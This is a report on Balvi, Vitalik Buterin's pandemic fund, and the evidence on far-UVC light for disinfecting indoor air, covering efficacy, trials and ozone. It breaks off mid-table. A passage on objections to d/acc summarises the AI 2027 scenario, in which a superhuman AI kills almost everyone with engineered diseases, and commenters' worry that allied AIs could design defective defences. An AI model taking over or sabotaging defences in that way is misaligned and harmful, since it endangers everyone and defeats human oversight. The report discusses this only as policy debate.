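# Balvi's grants for far-UVC light and airborne pathogen disinfection

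## What is Balvi, and why does Vitalik Buterin fund clean indoor air?

The Balvi Filantropic Fund, or Balvi, funds work on COVID and future pandemics. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set it up in 2022 to pay quickly for projects that other funders pass over. Balvi has spent part of its money on cleaning indoor air of pathogens with filters and germicidal ultraviolet light (GUV), which damages microbes so they can no longer multiply. One kind of GUV, called far-UVC, may be usable while people are in the room.

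Buterin's reasons are partly medical and partly political. Cleaner air should slow the spread of any airborne disease, including a new one, without requiring people to change how they live. He sees clean air as one application of a general theory about which technologies deserve extra support.

### Where the money came from

In May 2021, during a severe COVID wave in India, Buterin gave the Indian relief fund CryptoRelief about 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens and 500 of Ethereum's own coins. Shiba Inu is a joke cryptocurrency, and Buterin's holding was a windfall. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin 100 mln Shiba Inu fund backs anti covid efforts*, the gift was worth over $1.5 billion on paper, and sales of the tokens reportedly raised a little over $400 million. CoinGape is a trade site, so both figures deserve some caution, but a large gap is expected because nobody can sell that many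 tokens at the quoted price.

Early in 2022 CryptoRelief sent $100 million back to Buterin. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reported that he meant to spend it himself on riskier COVID science and relief projects around the world, and that he had co-founded Balvi to oversee the spending. In June 2023 he announced a further sum for COVID work. CryptoRelief and Balvi are separate organisations that drew on the same windfall. Buterin (2023) writes in *My techno-optimism* that CryptoRelief dealt with the immediate crisis and then turned to building up medical research in India, while Balvi took on long-shot projects to detect, prevent and treat airborne disease.

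Most public information about how Balvi chooses projects comes from organizations it has funded. According to the University of Maryland's *Record-breaking $9.4M crypto gift to fund study of air disinfection*, the fund's priority is to move fast on valuable COVID projects that institutional or commercial funders overlook as too early or too "outside the box". The UConn Foundation's *UConn Indoor Air Quality Initiative, Funded Through Cryptocurrency, Works to Protect Schools*, which announced a $300,000 grant, has nearly the same sentence, so the wording probably comes from Balvi. The foundation also calls Balvi an "investment and direct giving fund", so it is unclear how much of the money was given as gifts. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin adds that whatever Balvi funds must be open source, meaning that anyone may inspect, copy and build on the results.

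Balvi does not seem to have a public website, and no complete list of its grants has turned up. Buterin posted the fund's Ethereum address at the start, so anyone can see the amount and destination of each transfer out of it, but not the purpose. His 2023 essay links to two updates and lists the kinds of work funded up to then, without amounts. Three of them concern air: research and development on far-UVC; air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka, the United States and elsewhere; and cheap equipment for testing air quality. The others include vaccines, Long Covid research, rapid tests, masks and software that looks for early signs of an epidemic in public data.

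### How germicidal light cleans air

People with a respiratory infection breathe out particles small enough to stay aloft for hours in a closed room, so a person may catch the disease from someone at the far end of the room or someone who has already left. Ventilation replaces the contaminated air, and filters remove the particles from it. Germicidal light disables the microbes inside the particles but leaves the particles in the air. According to Open Philanthropy, another grant-maker, the ultraviolet damages the microbe's DNA, which stops it from multiplying and causing infection.

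The older lamps mostly emit light at a wavelength of 254 nanometres (nm), which also reddens skin and inflames eyes. Installers therefore mount them high on the wall so that they shine above people's heads, and rely on air currents to carry the room's air up through the beam. This arrangement is called upper-room UV. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, about 200 to 235 nm, and in practice mostly 222 nm from krypton-chloride lamps. Vivian Belenky of the lamp maker Aerolamp said on the Complex Systems podcast episode *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room* that far-UVC attracts interest because proteins absorb it very heavily. The outermost layer of a person's skin stops most of the light before it reaches living cells, while a virus is too small to have such a layer. A far-UVC lamp can therefore shine into the whole room, people included, if the dose stays low enough.

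Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour. In one air change, a volume of outside air equal to the room's volume enters the room. Fresh air mixes with stale air, so one air change clears about 63% of what was floating there, and the share left after t hours at λ air changes per hour is e^(−λt). Complex Systems gives typical rates of about 0.5 for a house, 1.5 for an office and 10 to 20 for hospitals and aircraft, against a target of 5 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A lamp brings in no air, so engineers rate it in equivalent air changes per hour, the ventilation rate that would remove infectious particles as fast as the lamp inactivates them. These rates add to the room's ventilation rate, so if an office with 1.5 air changes per hour installs a lamp worth another 6, the total is 7.5, and the amount of live virus in the air settles at a fifth of what it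 was.

### Buterin's case for clean air

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin gives four reasons he expects more pandemics: cities are growing denser, more people are flying, factory farms breed new strains of influenza, and bioengineering has made it much easier to construct a dangerous pathogen. The last worries him especially because an engineered plague can't be traced to its source the way a nuclear missile can. He writes that in 2023 it was already possible to design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the product within five days.

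Buterin also makes a political argument. Technology can make either attack or defence easier, and he thinks free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with very little central power. Where attack is easy, people turn to a strong protector, who may then become a danger to them. He calls the resulting programme d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). It means speeding up technology while favouring the kinds that protect people, and among those, the kinds that do not hand control to a central authority.

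COVID is his usual example of what happens otherwise. In the same essay, Buterin blames centralised authority for the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive distancing and vaccine mandates for a political backlash that may last for decades. A defence that needs no mandates can appeal even to people who disagree with him about them.

Buterin's model is nineteenth-century water engineering. Cities defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply, which kept people safe without their having to think about it. In *My techno-optimism*, he wants the same for air, a world "hardened" against airborne disease "by default". Public health would be built into ordinary life, so no government would need to use what he calls "the sledgehammer of social compulsion".

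People compared clean air to clean water long before Buterin was born. Zimmer and Gutman (2026) report in *The New York Times* that William and Mildred Wells, who discovered the threat of airborne germs in the 1930s, put ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia classrooms and protected the children from a measles epidemic in 1940. Mildred Wells later wrote that pure air deserved the same importance as pure water and pure milk, but the couple's colleagues were not persuaded. Ultraviolet light became a routine treatment for drinking water, as the biosecurity researcher Jacob Swett points out in Complex Systems' *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett*, but its use on air stayed rare.

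Another advantage of cleaning the air is that it does not depend on knowing what the pathogen is. Developers of a vaccine or test must wait until somebody has sequenced the virus, but a filter catches particles whatever is in them, and ultraviolet light attacks genetic material, which every virus and bacterium has. Air cleaning can therefore work in the weeks before a vaccine or test is available. Buterin illustrates this with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears and laboratories sequence it, but instructions for making a vaccine are still weeks away. Most people do nothing, because widespread filtering and ventilation already protect them fairly well. Two months later the outbreak is over, although simulations had suggested that in an earlier decade the disease might have been five times worse than COVID.

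Buterin's story relies more on individual behaviour than his slogans suggest. Transmission only falls low enough once 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. In his telling, clean air reduces the need for behaviour change enough that a modest, voluntary amount is sufficient.

Buterin's demand for open source follows from the same distrust of central control. He considers the biotechnology industry's resistance to public scrutiny a mild form of centralisation, and thinks closed products lose public trust and turn a shared problem into a competition between teams. He acknowledges that a project with no secrets may have trouble making money. He writes that some of Balvi's grantees have built businesses on open-source work, but that other important projects will need continuing support from donors.

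Buterin puts numbers on clean air only in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases that spread quietly until a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin replies that such a clean victory is much harder in a world with good defences, and the first defences he lists are air filtering, ventilation and ultraviolet light. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, that telling infected people at once to quarantine might cut it by another factor of three, and that even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, within the range of 10 to 20 that he gives for the whole package. He says this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

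R0, the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, is usually estimated at 12 to 18 for measles. An outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person. An 18-fold cut in transmission would bring measles to between 0.7 and 1, which is just about enough. A tenfold cut would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, so it would still spread unless some people were already immune. The fourfold cut from cleaner air alone would leave measles at 3 to 4.5, but it would be enough for a disease like the first strain of COVID, with an R0 of around 3. These are loose guesses, and Buterin calls his own arguments speculative, but they suggest that air cleaning contributes the largest single reduction and that other measures are also needed against the most contagious diseases.

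Buterin has more recently described this preference in general terms. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a conversation from May 2026, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", systems that give people safety and coordination without taking away their freedom. A lamp that makes a classroom safer without requiring the children to do anything would fit that description well.

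### Does clean air favour defence, and are some rooms enough?

Clean air technology meets the defensive half of the d/acc test more clearly than most of what Balvi funds. Research on pathogens and vaccines can produce knowledge that an attacker could use, while a better air filter has no obvious use in an attack. The protection is limited, because an attacker could choose a disease that spreads through food, touch or insects, or a poison gas, which ultraviolet light doesn't protect against.

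The decentralised half is harder, and the comparison with cholera is weaker here. Waterworks are highly centralised. One utility treats a whole city's water, taxes or compulsory fees pay for it, and households don't have to decide anything. For clean air, each building needs its own equipment, and somebody has to buy it, switch it on and replace the lamps. Either millions of owners choose to do that or building codes make them, and a building code is also a mandate, even if it falls only on landlords. Current codes do little to help. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks [revised]* notes that indoor air standards take no account of infectious disease.

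The ordinary economic argument for spending public or charitable money on clean air is that owners will tend to buy less of it than would be good for everyone. A shop that cleans its air also protects the people its customers would otherwise infect, but it cannot charge them. One commenter on *First clean water, now clean air*, an essay that compares the two at length, argued that the air in a house or office is a private good, which companies can sell directly to the people who breathe it. The same commenter also wondered whether lead paint was a better parallel than water, since buyers of paint did not know enough to insist on the safe product.

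How many rooms would have to have the equipment? A little algebra helps. Let f be the share of all infections that happen in rooms due to get it, and let k be the factor by which it cuts infection there. The number of people each case infects then falls from R0 to

R = R0 × (1 − f + f/k)

Even perfect equipment cannot bring R below R0 × (1 − f), because transmission in the other rooms is unchanged. To get Buterin's fourfold cut from equipment that reduces infection tenfold, f has to be about 83%. Offices, schools and shops would probably not reach that share without homes, where people spend long hours close together. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, the first version of the essay on air standards, estimated that mass deployment of ventilation, filtration and germicidal light would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%, or about threefold, and that this would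 be roughly a third of the effort needed to prevent such a pandemic. The estimated cut is slightly smaller than Buterin's guess.

So treating some rooms usually won't stop an outbreak, but it can slow it enormously. If each case infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If clean air halves transmission, that round has about 58. The epidemic is still growing, but health services have gained months to find it and prepare a vaccine, the period Buterin's 2042 story is about.

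The order in which rooms are treated also matters, because a few crowded ones can cause a large share of infections. An interview in Open Access Government's *Revolutionising indoor air quality to stop pandemics with Germicidal Ultraviolet GUV technology* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for such super-spreading. A room needs about one equivalent air change per hour for each infectious dose that the sick person breathes out per hour, and people can breathe out hundreds. Take a classroom of 200 cubic metres in which 20 people each breathe half a cubic metre an hour, and a sick child exhales 100 doses an hour. At 1.5 air changes an hour, the class inhales about three doses an hour in total. At 15, a good hospital rate, it inhales one every three hours, and at 100, one every twenty hours. These figures ignore virus that dies or settles by itself. The rule looks strict for everyday purposes, since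 going from 1.5 to 15 already removes nine-tenths of the risk. But it explains the interest in light for the worst cases, because according to the interview, GUV is the only technology that comes close to such rates.

### Objections to d/acc

Most published criticism of d/acc concerns AI, and only some of it applies to lamps and filters. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is preferable where it is possible, but objects that it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, he argues, because they cannot put everyone in body armour. Buterin had made the same concession about body armour in 2023, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Airborne disease looks like a case for armour, since a natural virus has no culprit to catch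 and the maker of an engineered one may never be found.

The more serious worry is whether the defences will be built in time. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, remarked that people rarely build defences before they need them. Even COVID, he wrote, did not end laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone lead to a large investment in protection. Buterin made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that everyone agrees in theory that every room should have a filter or ultraviolet light, but that people stopped thinking about the problem once they were sick of lockdowns. This neglect is a reason why a fund like his might be useful, but also a reason to doubt that the projects will spread very far once the fund has paid for them.

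A related objection is that defensive infrastructure takes decades to build, while dangerous AI may be five years away. Buterin raised this himself when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2024, and called it a fair critique. He answered that his own forecasts range from five to five hundred years, so it makes sense to do some work on every timescale, and that people who want to delay AI still need to say what the extra time is for.

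Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, doubted that the defences would work even if there were time to build them. In the scenario, the best AIs are all allied and would design the defences, so they could produce bad ones. Kokotajlo thought that even friendly AIs would probably lose if they were six months behind. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag need not be fatal, because any plan that depends on physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, including an AI's plan to seize power. Demski's objection is strong against some of what Buterin imagines, such as wearable devices that print medicines on demand, but much weaker against air filters and germicidal lamps, which factories already make. Lamps installed in 2026 would not depend on the cooperation of AIs in 2030, although very few have been installed so far.

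*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a short and broadly sympathetic note, raises a different problem. The programme depends on builders sticking to its criteria, but incentives shape what builders come to value. For clean air, the criterion most at risk is probably open source. Balvi can require it of the projects it funds, but a company that makes its living from lamps has a strong incentive to keep its designs to itself, and Balvi can't stop it from doing so if it never took Balvi's money.

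## How well does germicidal ultraviolet light stop airborne infection?

There is strong evidence that germicidal light reliably inactivates microbes in the air of a room, although the best-known number for this effect is less certain than it appears. There is little evidence on whether people who use the room then fall ill less often. This is much harder to show because they also meet infected people elsewhere and can catch a disease by touch or from a cough in the face. In 2022, Balvi gave $9.4 million to a University of Maryland laboratory that wanted to improve the evidence on illness.

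### Microbes in a test room

The best-known result comes from *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a sealed 32-cubic-metre chamber at the University of Leeds, about the size of a small bedroom, ventilated at three air changes per hour. Throughout the experiment they released *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium, into the air continuously, much as a sick person in the room would. They waited an hour for the concentration to settle, took ten air samples, then switched on far-UVC lamps in the ceiling and sampled for another 50 minutes. Five lamps at the brightest setting cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4%, and the concentration reached this new level in under five minutes.

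Eadie and colleagues put this at 184 equivalent air changes per hour. The lamps' rate u adds to the ventilation rate λ, so in a well-mixed room with a steady source of microbes

share of live microbes left = λ / (λ + u)

With λ = 3 and u = 184, the share left is 3/187, or 1.6%. In practice, researchers measure the share and calculate u as λ × (1/share − 1). When the share is close to zero, a small error in it changes u a lot. The standard deviation of the Leeds result was only 0.7 percentage points, but that is enough to spread the estimate of u from 128 to 322.

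An equivalent air change is also relative to a particular pathogen in a room of a particular size, as Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, define it. A lamp therefore has no single rating that a manufacturer could print on the box. Even in the same chamber with the same bacteria, the rate depended heavily on the setting:

| Setting | Average irradiance at head height (µW/cm²) | Reduction in live bacteria | Equivalent air changes per hour |
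|---|---|---|---|
| High, five lamps | 2.73 | 98.4% | 184 (128–322) |
| High, one lamp | 0.57 | 93.7% | 33–66 |
| Medium, five lamps | 0.14 | 92.0% | 35 (27–46) |
| Medium, one lamp | 0.03 | 65.9% | about 6 |
| Low, five lamps | 0.01 | 28.7% | about 1 |

The last two rates come from the formula above, and the others from Eadie and colleagues. The high setting stayed within the American exposure limit for skin, but with five lamps the average dose at head height was more than three times the stricter international limit. The medium setting was close to the international limit at its brightest point and well below it on average. Where the international limit applies, 35 is more realistic than 184, or somewhat more than 35 if installers place the lamps carefully. That is still higher than the 6 to 16 that Eadie and colleagues estimated for a portable air cleaner in the same chamber.

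The rates don't rise in proportion to the light. From low to medium, the light increased tenfold and the rate about 30-fold. From medium to high, the light increased almost 20-fold but the rate only fivefold. So it would be unwise to scale one result to a brighter or dimmer room.

Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, describe a later test in an occupied room, where Columbia University staff clean mouse cages. Tipping out the used bedding stirs up large amounts of mouse norovirus, which is harmless to humans. The researchers put four far-UVC fixtures in the ceiling and switched them on and off in alternate weeks for four months. Air samples contained 99.8% less infectious virus when the lamps were on.

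The room already had 36 air changes per hour, so the formula gives the lamps an implausibly high rate of 14,800. The formula only holds for well-mixed air, and much of the fresh air in that room probably flowed from the ceiling to the door without passing the sampler. A standard correction for poor mixing lowers the estimate to 1,480, with a confidence interval from 200 to 3,600. The drop in virus is convincing, but converting it into air changes is mostly guesswork.

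Far-UVC has not clearly outperformed the older lamps used for upper-room UV. In *Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology*, Memic, Cadnum and Donskey (2025) sprayed MS2, a virus that infects only bacteria, into a room with six air changes per hour. After an hour, ventilation alone had reduced the virus by about three orders of magnitude. They reported reductions of 5.6 to 6.9 orders of magnitude for upper-room UV, 6.6 to 6.8 for two far-UVC devices and 4.6 for a portable filter, with no significant difference between the two kinds of light. They released the virus in one short burst and repeated each test only three times, so they could have missed a modest difference. MS2 is also fairly resistant to ultraviolet, and many respiratory viruses should be easier to inactivate.

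### From test microbes to human breath

Buonanno and colleagues point out that the Leeds result is puzzling because it far exceeds what benchtop measurements predict. Researchers measure a microbe's sensitivity to light by blowing it past a lamp in a small benchtop apparatus. At the sensitivity measured this way for *S. aureus*, 184 equivalent air changes per hour would need an average irradiance of about 42 µW/cm², but the average in the Leeds chamber was between 2 and 3. If the benchtop figure is right, the lamps should have provided only about 10 equivalent air changes per hour, no better than a decent portable filter.

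The gap is even larger in the mouse room. Buonanno and colleagues suggest that benchtop tests may understate the light's effect, perhaps because particles tumble more in a real room, or because droplets from a laboratory nebuliser differ from those in the room. They think the gap needs more investigation. Until someone explains it, the room results are a weak basis for predicting how well a lamp will work elsewhere.

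Viruses may well be easier to inactivate than the Leeds bacteria. Using the same kind of benchtop apparatus, Buonanno and colleagues measured an inactivation constant of about 20 cm²/mJ for H1N1 influenza, 12.4 for a common-cold coronavirus and 2.4 for mouse norovirus. Air in the Leeds chamber received about 8.5 mJ/cm² of light per hour at the high setting. Multiplying each constant by that dose gives roughly 170 equivalent air changes per hour for influenza, 105 for the coronavirus and 20 for norovirus, ignoring the small share of each virus that resists the light. A figure near 184 is therefore plausible for influenza, even with the pessimistic benchtop numbers.

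But laboratories have reportedly published inactivation rates for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID, that differ by a factor of 8.4. An error of that size would reduce 184 equivalent air changes to 22. With three air changes of ventilation, the share of live virus left would then be 12% instead of 1.6%, so the lamp would still be useful but much less effective.

Human breath adds another uncertainty. People exhale viruses in droplets that contain salt, mucus and protein, while most laboratory droplets are simpler. Proteins absorb far-UVC strongly, which helps protect living skin but might also shield a virus inside a droplet. But Buonanno and colleagues cite evidence that much of the damage at these wavelengths begins in the virus's own proteins, which pass the energy on to its genetic material. Experiments are needed to show how these effects balance in real breath.

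EXHALE, a grant programme of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, is meant to provide that experiment. According to *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient*, from the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), Blueprint awarded about $1 million to two teams in October 2025. The UNMC team is to test far-UVC on influenza and SARS-CoV-2 in aerosols from people, and a team from Emory University and Virginia Tech is to test it on influenza. Blueprint expected initial results in mid-2026, but none have been found so far.

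Such a test depends on capturing live virus from a person's breath, which is difficult. Emory University (2026) announced in March that researchers had used a new air-sampling system to do this with volunteers they had deliberately infected with influenza. Some volunteers seemed far more likely than others to pass on the virus, so a trial with only a few sick people could be misleading.

### Do fewer people fall ill?

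The oldest evidence, which concerns upper-room UV, is encouraging. Besides the Wellses' work in Philadelphia classrooms, Eadie and colleagues cite an experiment in which guinea pigs shared the air of tuberculosis patients. About 35% of the animals caught tuberculosis without the lamps and 9.5% with them. Air was the only plausible route of infection in that experiment, whereas people in ordinary buildings can be infected in many other ways.

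The best modern trial found a small effect or none. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) fitted conventional ultraviolet appliances in the communal areas of four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two matched zones, which took turns having the appliances on for six weeks at a time for just over two years. Residents had 227 acute respiratory infections in the periods with ultraviolet and 248 in those without. The rate ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.09, so the result is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none.

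A further analysis of the trend in infections over the whole trial did find a significant reduction of 12.2%. But Shoubridge and colleagues only added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight. They designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, and an effect that large now looks unlikely for this arrangement.

The trial can't show whether the appliances worked poorly or the infections happened elsewhere. The researchers left the bedrooms untreated, and residents could catch an infection there from a carer or visitor. If the appliances had prevented every infection in the communal areas, a 9% reduction would mean that only about 9% of infections happened there, and stronger lamps would have made no difference.

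A much weaker study of far-UVC reported a much larger effect. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes over six months. One home had lamps only in its common rooms, one had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% less frequent in the home with lamps only in the common rooms, after adjustment for age. In the home with lamps in both, they were 31% less frequent, with a confidence interval from a 77% reduction to a doubling.

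The home with more lamps had a worse result than the home with fewer, although more lamps should have helped more. Each group had only one home, and the researchers did not assign the homes at random, so anything peculiar to a home could explain the difference. The home with the best result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The count also included urinary infections, many of which come from a resident's own bacteria. Kristensen and colleagues call the findings preliminary and acknowledge the lack of a dose-response relationship. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which makes the lamps, and this is another reason to wait for a better trial.

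One trial is under way in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia. Its protocol, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, compares far-UVC lamps with identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light. The researchers randomly assign the lamps to different parts of each care home, and neither residents nor staff are supposed to know which type they have. The researchers will compare rates of respiratory illness over three years. They will also track delirium and sudden loss of mobility, since frail people with flu often lack the usual cough and fever. This design avoids most of the problems of the Danish study but, like that study, treats only common areas, so a disappointing result would be hard to interpret.

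Open Philanthropy has recommended $3.2 million for research at Columbia University that includes measuring disease transmission directly and running tests on more viruses and on fungi. None of these care-home trials appears to be a Balvi project. Balvi's main contribution to this question is its gift to Maryland.

### The Maryland gift and the flu hotel

The gift supports the laboratory of Donald Milton, who has spent much of his career arguing that respiratory viruses spread through the air. According to the University of Maryland, it had five parts: adding ultraviolet light and filters to a flu trial in a hotel, testing lamp designs with harmless viruses, a study in local restaurants, research on public attitudes, and training for installers. The gift covers germicidal ultraviolet in general, not far-UVC specifically. Milton's laboratory already used a type of germicidal system that he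 said could kill half the germs in a room's air every two minutes or less. That is about 21 equivalent air changes per hour or more.

The hotel trial, the largest scientific project of the five, began with $15 million from the US National Institutes of Health. *Welcome to the Hotel Influenza*, a 2024 feature in the university's magazine, *Terp*, puts the total from the Institutes and Balvi at $20 million, which suggests that about half of Balvi's gift went to the trial. Balvi also donated the machines the team used to test volunteers for flu.

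Milton wanted to study how influenza spreads from one person to another under controlled conditions. His team brought together "donors", who had caught flu naturally, and healthy "recipients" on a sealed-off hotel floor in Baltimore. Some recipients wore face shields and cleaned their hands every 15 minutes, which should block spray and touch but not fine particles in the air. If they caught flu as often as the other recipients, the virus was probably spreading through the air. The team could then clean the air with filters or ultraviolet light and see whether infections fell.

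In an earlier trial, researchers put a laboratory strain of flu into donors' noses, but this produced only one infection. To avoid that problem, the EMIT-2 researchers used donors who had caught flu naturally, but they had to find them at the right moment. In 2023 the flu season ended before the first group of recipients checked in. In January 2024 the only donor turned out to have a common-cold coronavirus. Lai, Sobhani and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating modes of influenza transmission (EMIT-2)* that 505 people expressed interest in being donors and that the team eventually admitted six, including the one with the coronavirus.

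That left five donors with flu and 11 recipients, in two groups. They spent 82 hours together over 23 sessions, playing cards, dancing, doing yoga and passing around a pen or tablet. The team limited ventilation to between a quarter and half an air change per hour, and carbon dioxide in the room reached 5,300 parts per million, more than ten times the outdoor level. No recipient caught flu. Lai and colleagues found a marked rise in antibodies in only one recipient, who had been vaccinated just after leaving the hotel, although *Terp* had mentioned a recipient with signs of infection in a blood test.

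Zero infections among 11 people is weak evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a true risk of up to about 24% per person. Lai and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of infections. First, the donors had plenty of virus in their noses but rarely coughed, and only one of their 16 breath samples contained virus that would grow in culture. Second, the recipients were 36 years old on average, compared with 21 for the donors, and blood tests suggested that many had some immunity from earlier infections or vaccines. Third, the fans that controlled temperature and humidity mixed the air so fast that nobody breathed a concentrated plume from a donor's mouth.

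The low output of virus may by itself explain the result. Lai and colleagues estimate that on the worst afternoon they measured, each recipient inhaled about 750 copies of the virus's genetic material. Data from the earlier trial suggest it takes at least 140,000 copies to infect 63% of people. By those figures, a recipient's chance of infection that afternoon was at most about half a percent.

The published trial did not include the ultraviolet test or the filter test. The hotel's 222 nm lamps were in the hallways and the room where nurses took samples, to keep flu from spreading outside the experiment. In the room where donors and recipients met, the team ran portable air cleaners without their filters, so that the air would move the same way in "future experiments" with filters. The trial could not have shown a benefit from lamps in any case, because there were no infections to prevent.

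*Study*, a University of Maryland School of Public Health press release on the results, lists gifts from Balvi and The Flu Lab alongside federal and university funding. In an interim abstract, *Evaluating Modes of Influenza Transmission (EMIT-2)*, Lai, Coleman and colleagues (2025) had still promised a "definitive assessment" of how much flu spreads by inhalation. At the outset the team hoped to continue for up to three more winters, according to the school's *Public Health Researchers Look to Borrow … Your Flu?*, but the published results cover only 2023 and 2024. Lai and colleagues now recommend younger recipients, donors who cough, calmer air and a campus facility, which would avoid renting a hotel for months in case flu arrives.

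If they are right about plumes, air cleaning would also protect people less at close range. Equivalent air changes describe the average air in a room, but someone face to face with a sick person breathes air that left the other person's mouth seconds ago. At the average irradiance of the brightest Leeds setting, five seconds of light would inactivate only about a fifth of influenza virus, even with the high benchtop constant. At the brightest point, directly under a lamp, it would inactivate about three-quarters. Upper-room UV would have no effect until the plume had risen to the ceiling.

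Milton's team planned to address this problem with bacteriophages, harmless viruses that infect only bacteria. They would release them in rooms with people present and look for lamp arrangements that work even when the germs come from somebody sitting nearby. Researchers can run such tests in any season, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. The results could show which lamps reduce exposure at close range, though not how many infections that would prevent.

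The restaurant study, planned with the local chain Busboys and Poets, was meant to measure infections directly. Restaurants are a sensible setting because people take off their masks to eat and talk at close range. But customers spend only an hour or two there and the rest of the week elsewhere, so even very effective lamps might barely change how often they get sick. Studying staff would probably be more informative, because they spend whole shifts in the same air.

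## Is far-UVC light safe for the people in the room?

At the doses that current limits allow, far-UVC seems to do little immediate harm to skin or eyes, although long-term evidence is scarce. The lamps also turn some oxygen into ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs. In 2023, chemists at the University of Colorado, with support from Balvi, measured about ten times as much ozone as earlier reports had suggested. Until then, the amount was usually considered negligible. The extra ozone could matter in a poorly ventilated room with powerful lamps, though it is still small when ventilation is good and the lamps are modest.

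### How the lamps make ozone

Light with a wavelength below 242 nm has enough energy to split an oxygen molecule into two atoms. Each atom joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone. The 254 nm lamps in upper-room UV make no ozone if their coating blocks shorter wavelengths, but 222 nm lamps always make some. Krypton-chloride lamps also emit a faint band around 190 nm, which oxygen absorbs about a hundred times as strongly as 222 nm light, so a good lamp needs a filter to remove it.

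In *Significant Production of Ozone from Germicidal UV Lights at 222 nm* (2023), Peng, Day and colleagues tested eight lamps from five manufacturers in a Teflon chamber of about 21 cubic metres. They filled it with clean air, ran a lamp for several hours and measured the ozone. To work out how much light the air received, they also added a trace of a chemical that 222 nm light breaks down at a known rate and measured its decay. A common Ushio lamp module produced about 22 ppb of ozone an hour, almost exactly what they had calculated from its spectrum. Without its filter, it produced more than four times as much.

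Most of the lamps made ozone roughly in proportion to their light output, but one pre-production unit made 30 ppb an hour while giving off only a third as much light as the Ushio module. An electrical discharge inside its housing seemed to cause most of the ozone. A second unit of the same model made only 1.3 ppb an hour, and the manufacturer blamed the first unit's electrical assembly.

Earlier researchers had mostly measured ozone in small boxes, where the light hits a wall before it has passed through much air. It therefore makes less ozone, and the walls destroy a larger share of it. Some researchers may also have relied on cheap sensors. Peng and colleagues tried several and found them useless for measuring ozone from far-UVC, so building owners can't easily check their ozone levels either.

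Later work supports this result. In *Ozone Generation from a Germicidal Ultraviolet Lamp*, Link, Shore and colleagues (2023) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured 19.4 ppb of ozone an hour from one filtered lamp in a 31.5-cubic-metre steel chamber. That chamber is larger than the one in Colorado, so the rate amounts to about two-thirds more ozone by weight than the Ushio module generated there. Boulder's thin air reduces ozone production, which explains part of the difference.

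### How much ozone builds up

Peng and colleagues next put the Ushio module in a university office of 33 cubic metres and taped over the vents to imitate a poorly ventilated room. They switched the lamp on and off every three hours. Ozone typically rose by about 6.5 ppb and then levelled off, because ventilation and the room's surfaces were removing it as fast as the lamp made it. At that point

added ozone = P / (λ + k)

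where P is the lamp's production in ppb per hour, λ is the number of air changes per hour, and k is the rate at which ozone disappears on walls and furniture or in reactions with other chemicals. In the office P was 8.6, lower than in the chamber because the room was larger and the light travelled a shorter distance. The average k was 0.78. At 0.8 air changes an hour the formula gives 8.6/1.58, or 5.4 ppb, and at 3 it gives 2.3 ppb. The first figure is a little below the measured 6.5, but k varied between 0.5 and 2.3 during the experiment, and the lower value gives 6.6.

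Workplace guidelines for ozone are between 50 and 100 ppb, far above any of these numbers. Peng and colleagues object that ozone causes excess deaths at levels below the guidelines. *Effects of 222 nm Germicidal Ultraviolet Light on Aerosol and VOC Formation* (Jenks, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports average indoor levels of about 4 to 6 ppb without lamps, so a lamp in a poorly ventilated room could double them.

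Better ventilation is the usual remedy, but outdoor air contains ozone too. If the level outside is C, the outdoor air contributes C × λ/(λ + k). The table assumes 30 ppb outside, no loss of ozone on the way in, and the same lamp and surfaces as in the Colorado office:

| Air changes per hour | Ozone from the lamp (ppb) | Ozone from outdoors (ppb) | Total (ppb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 16.3 |
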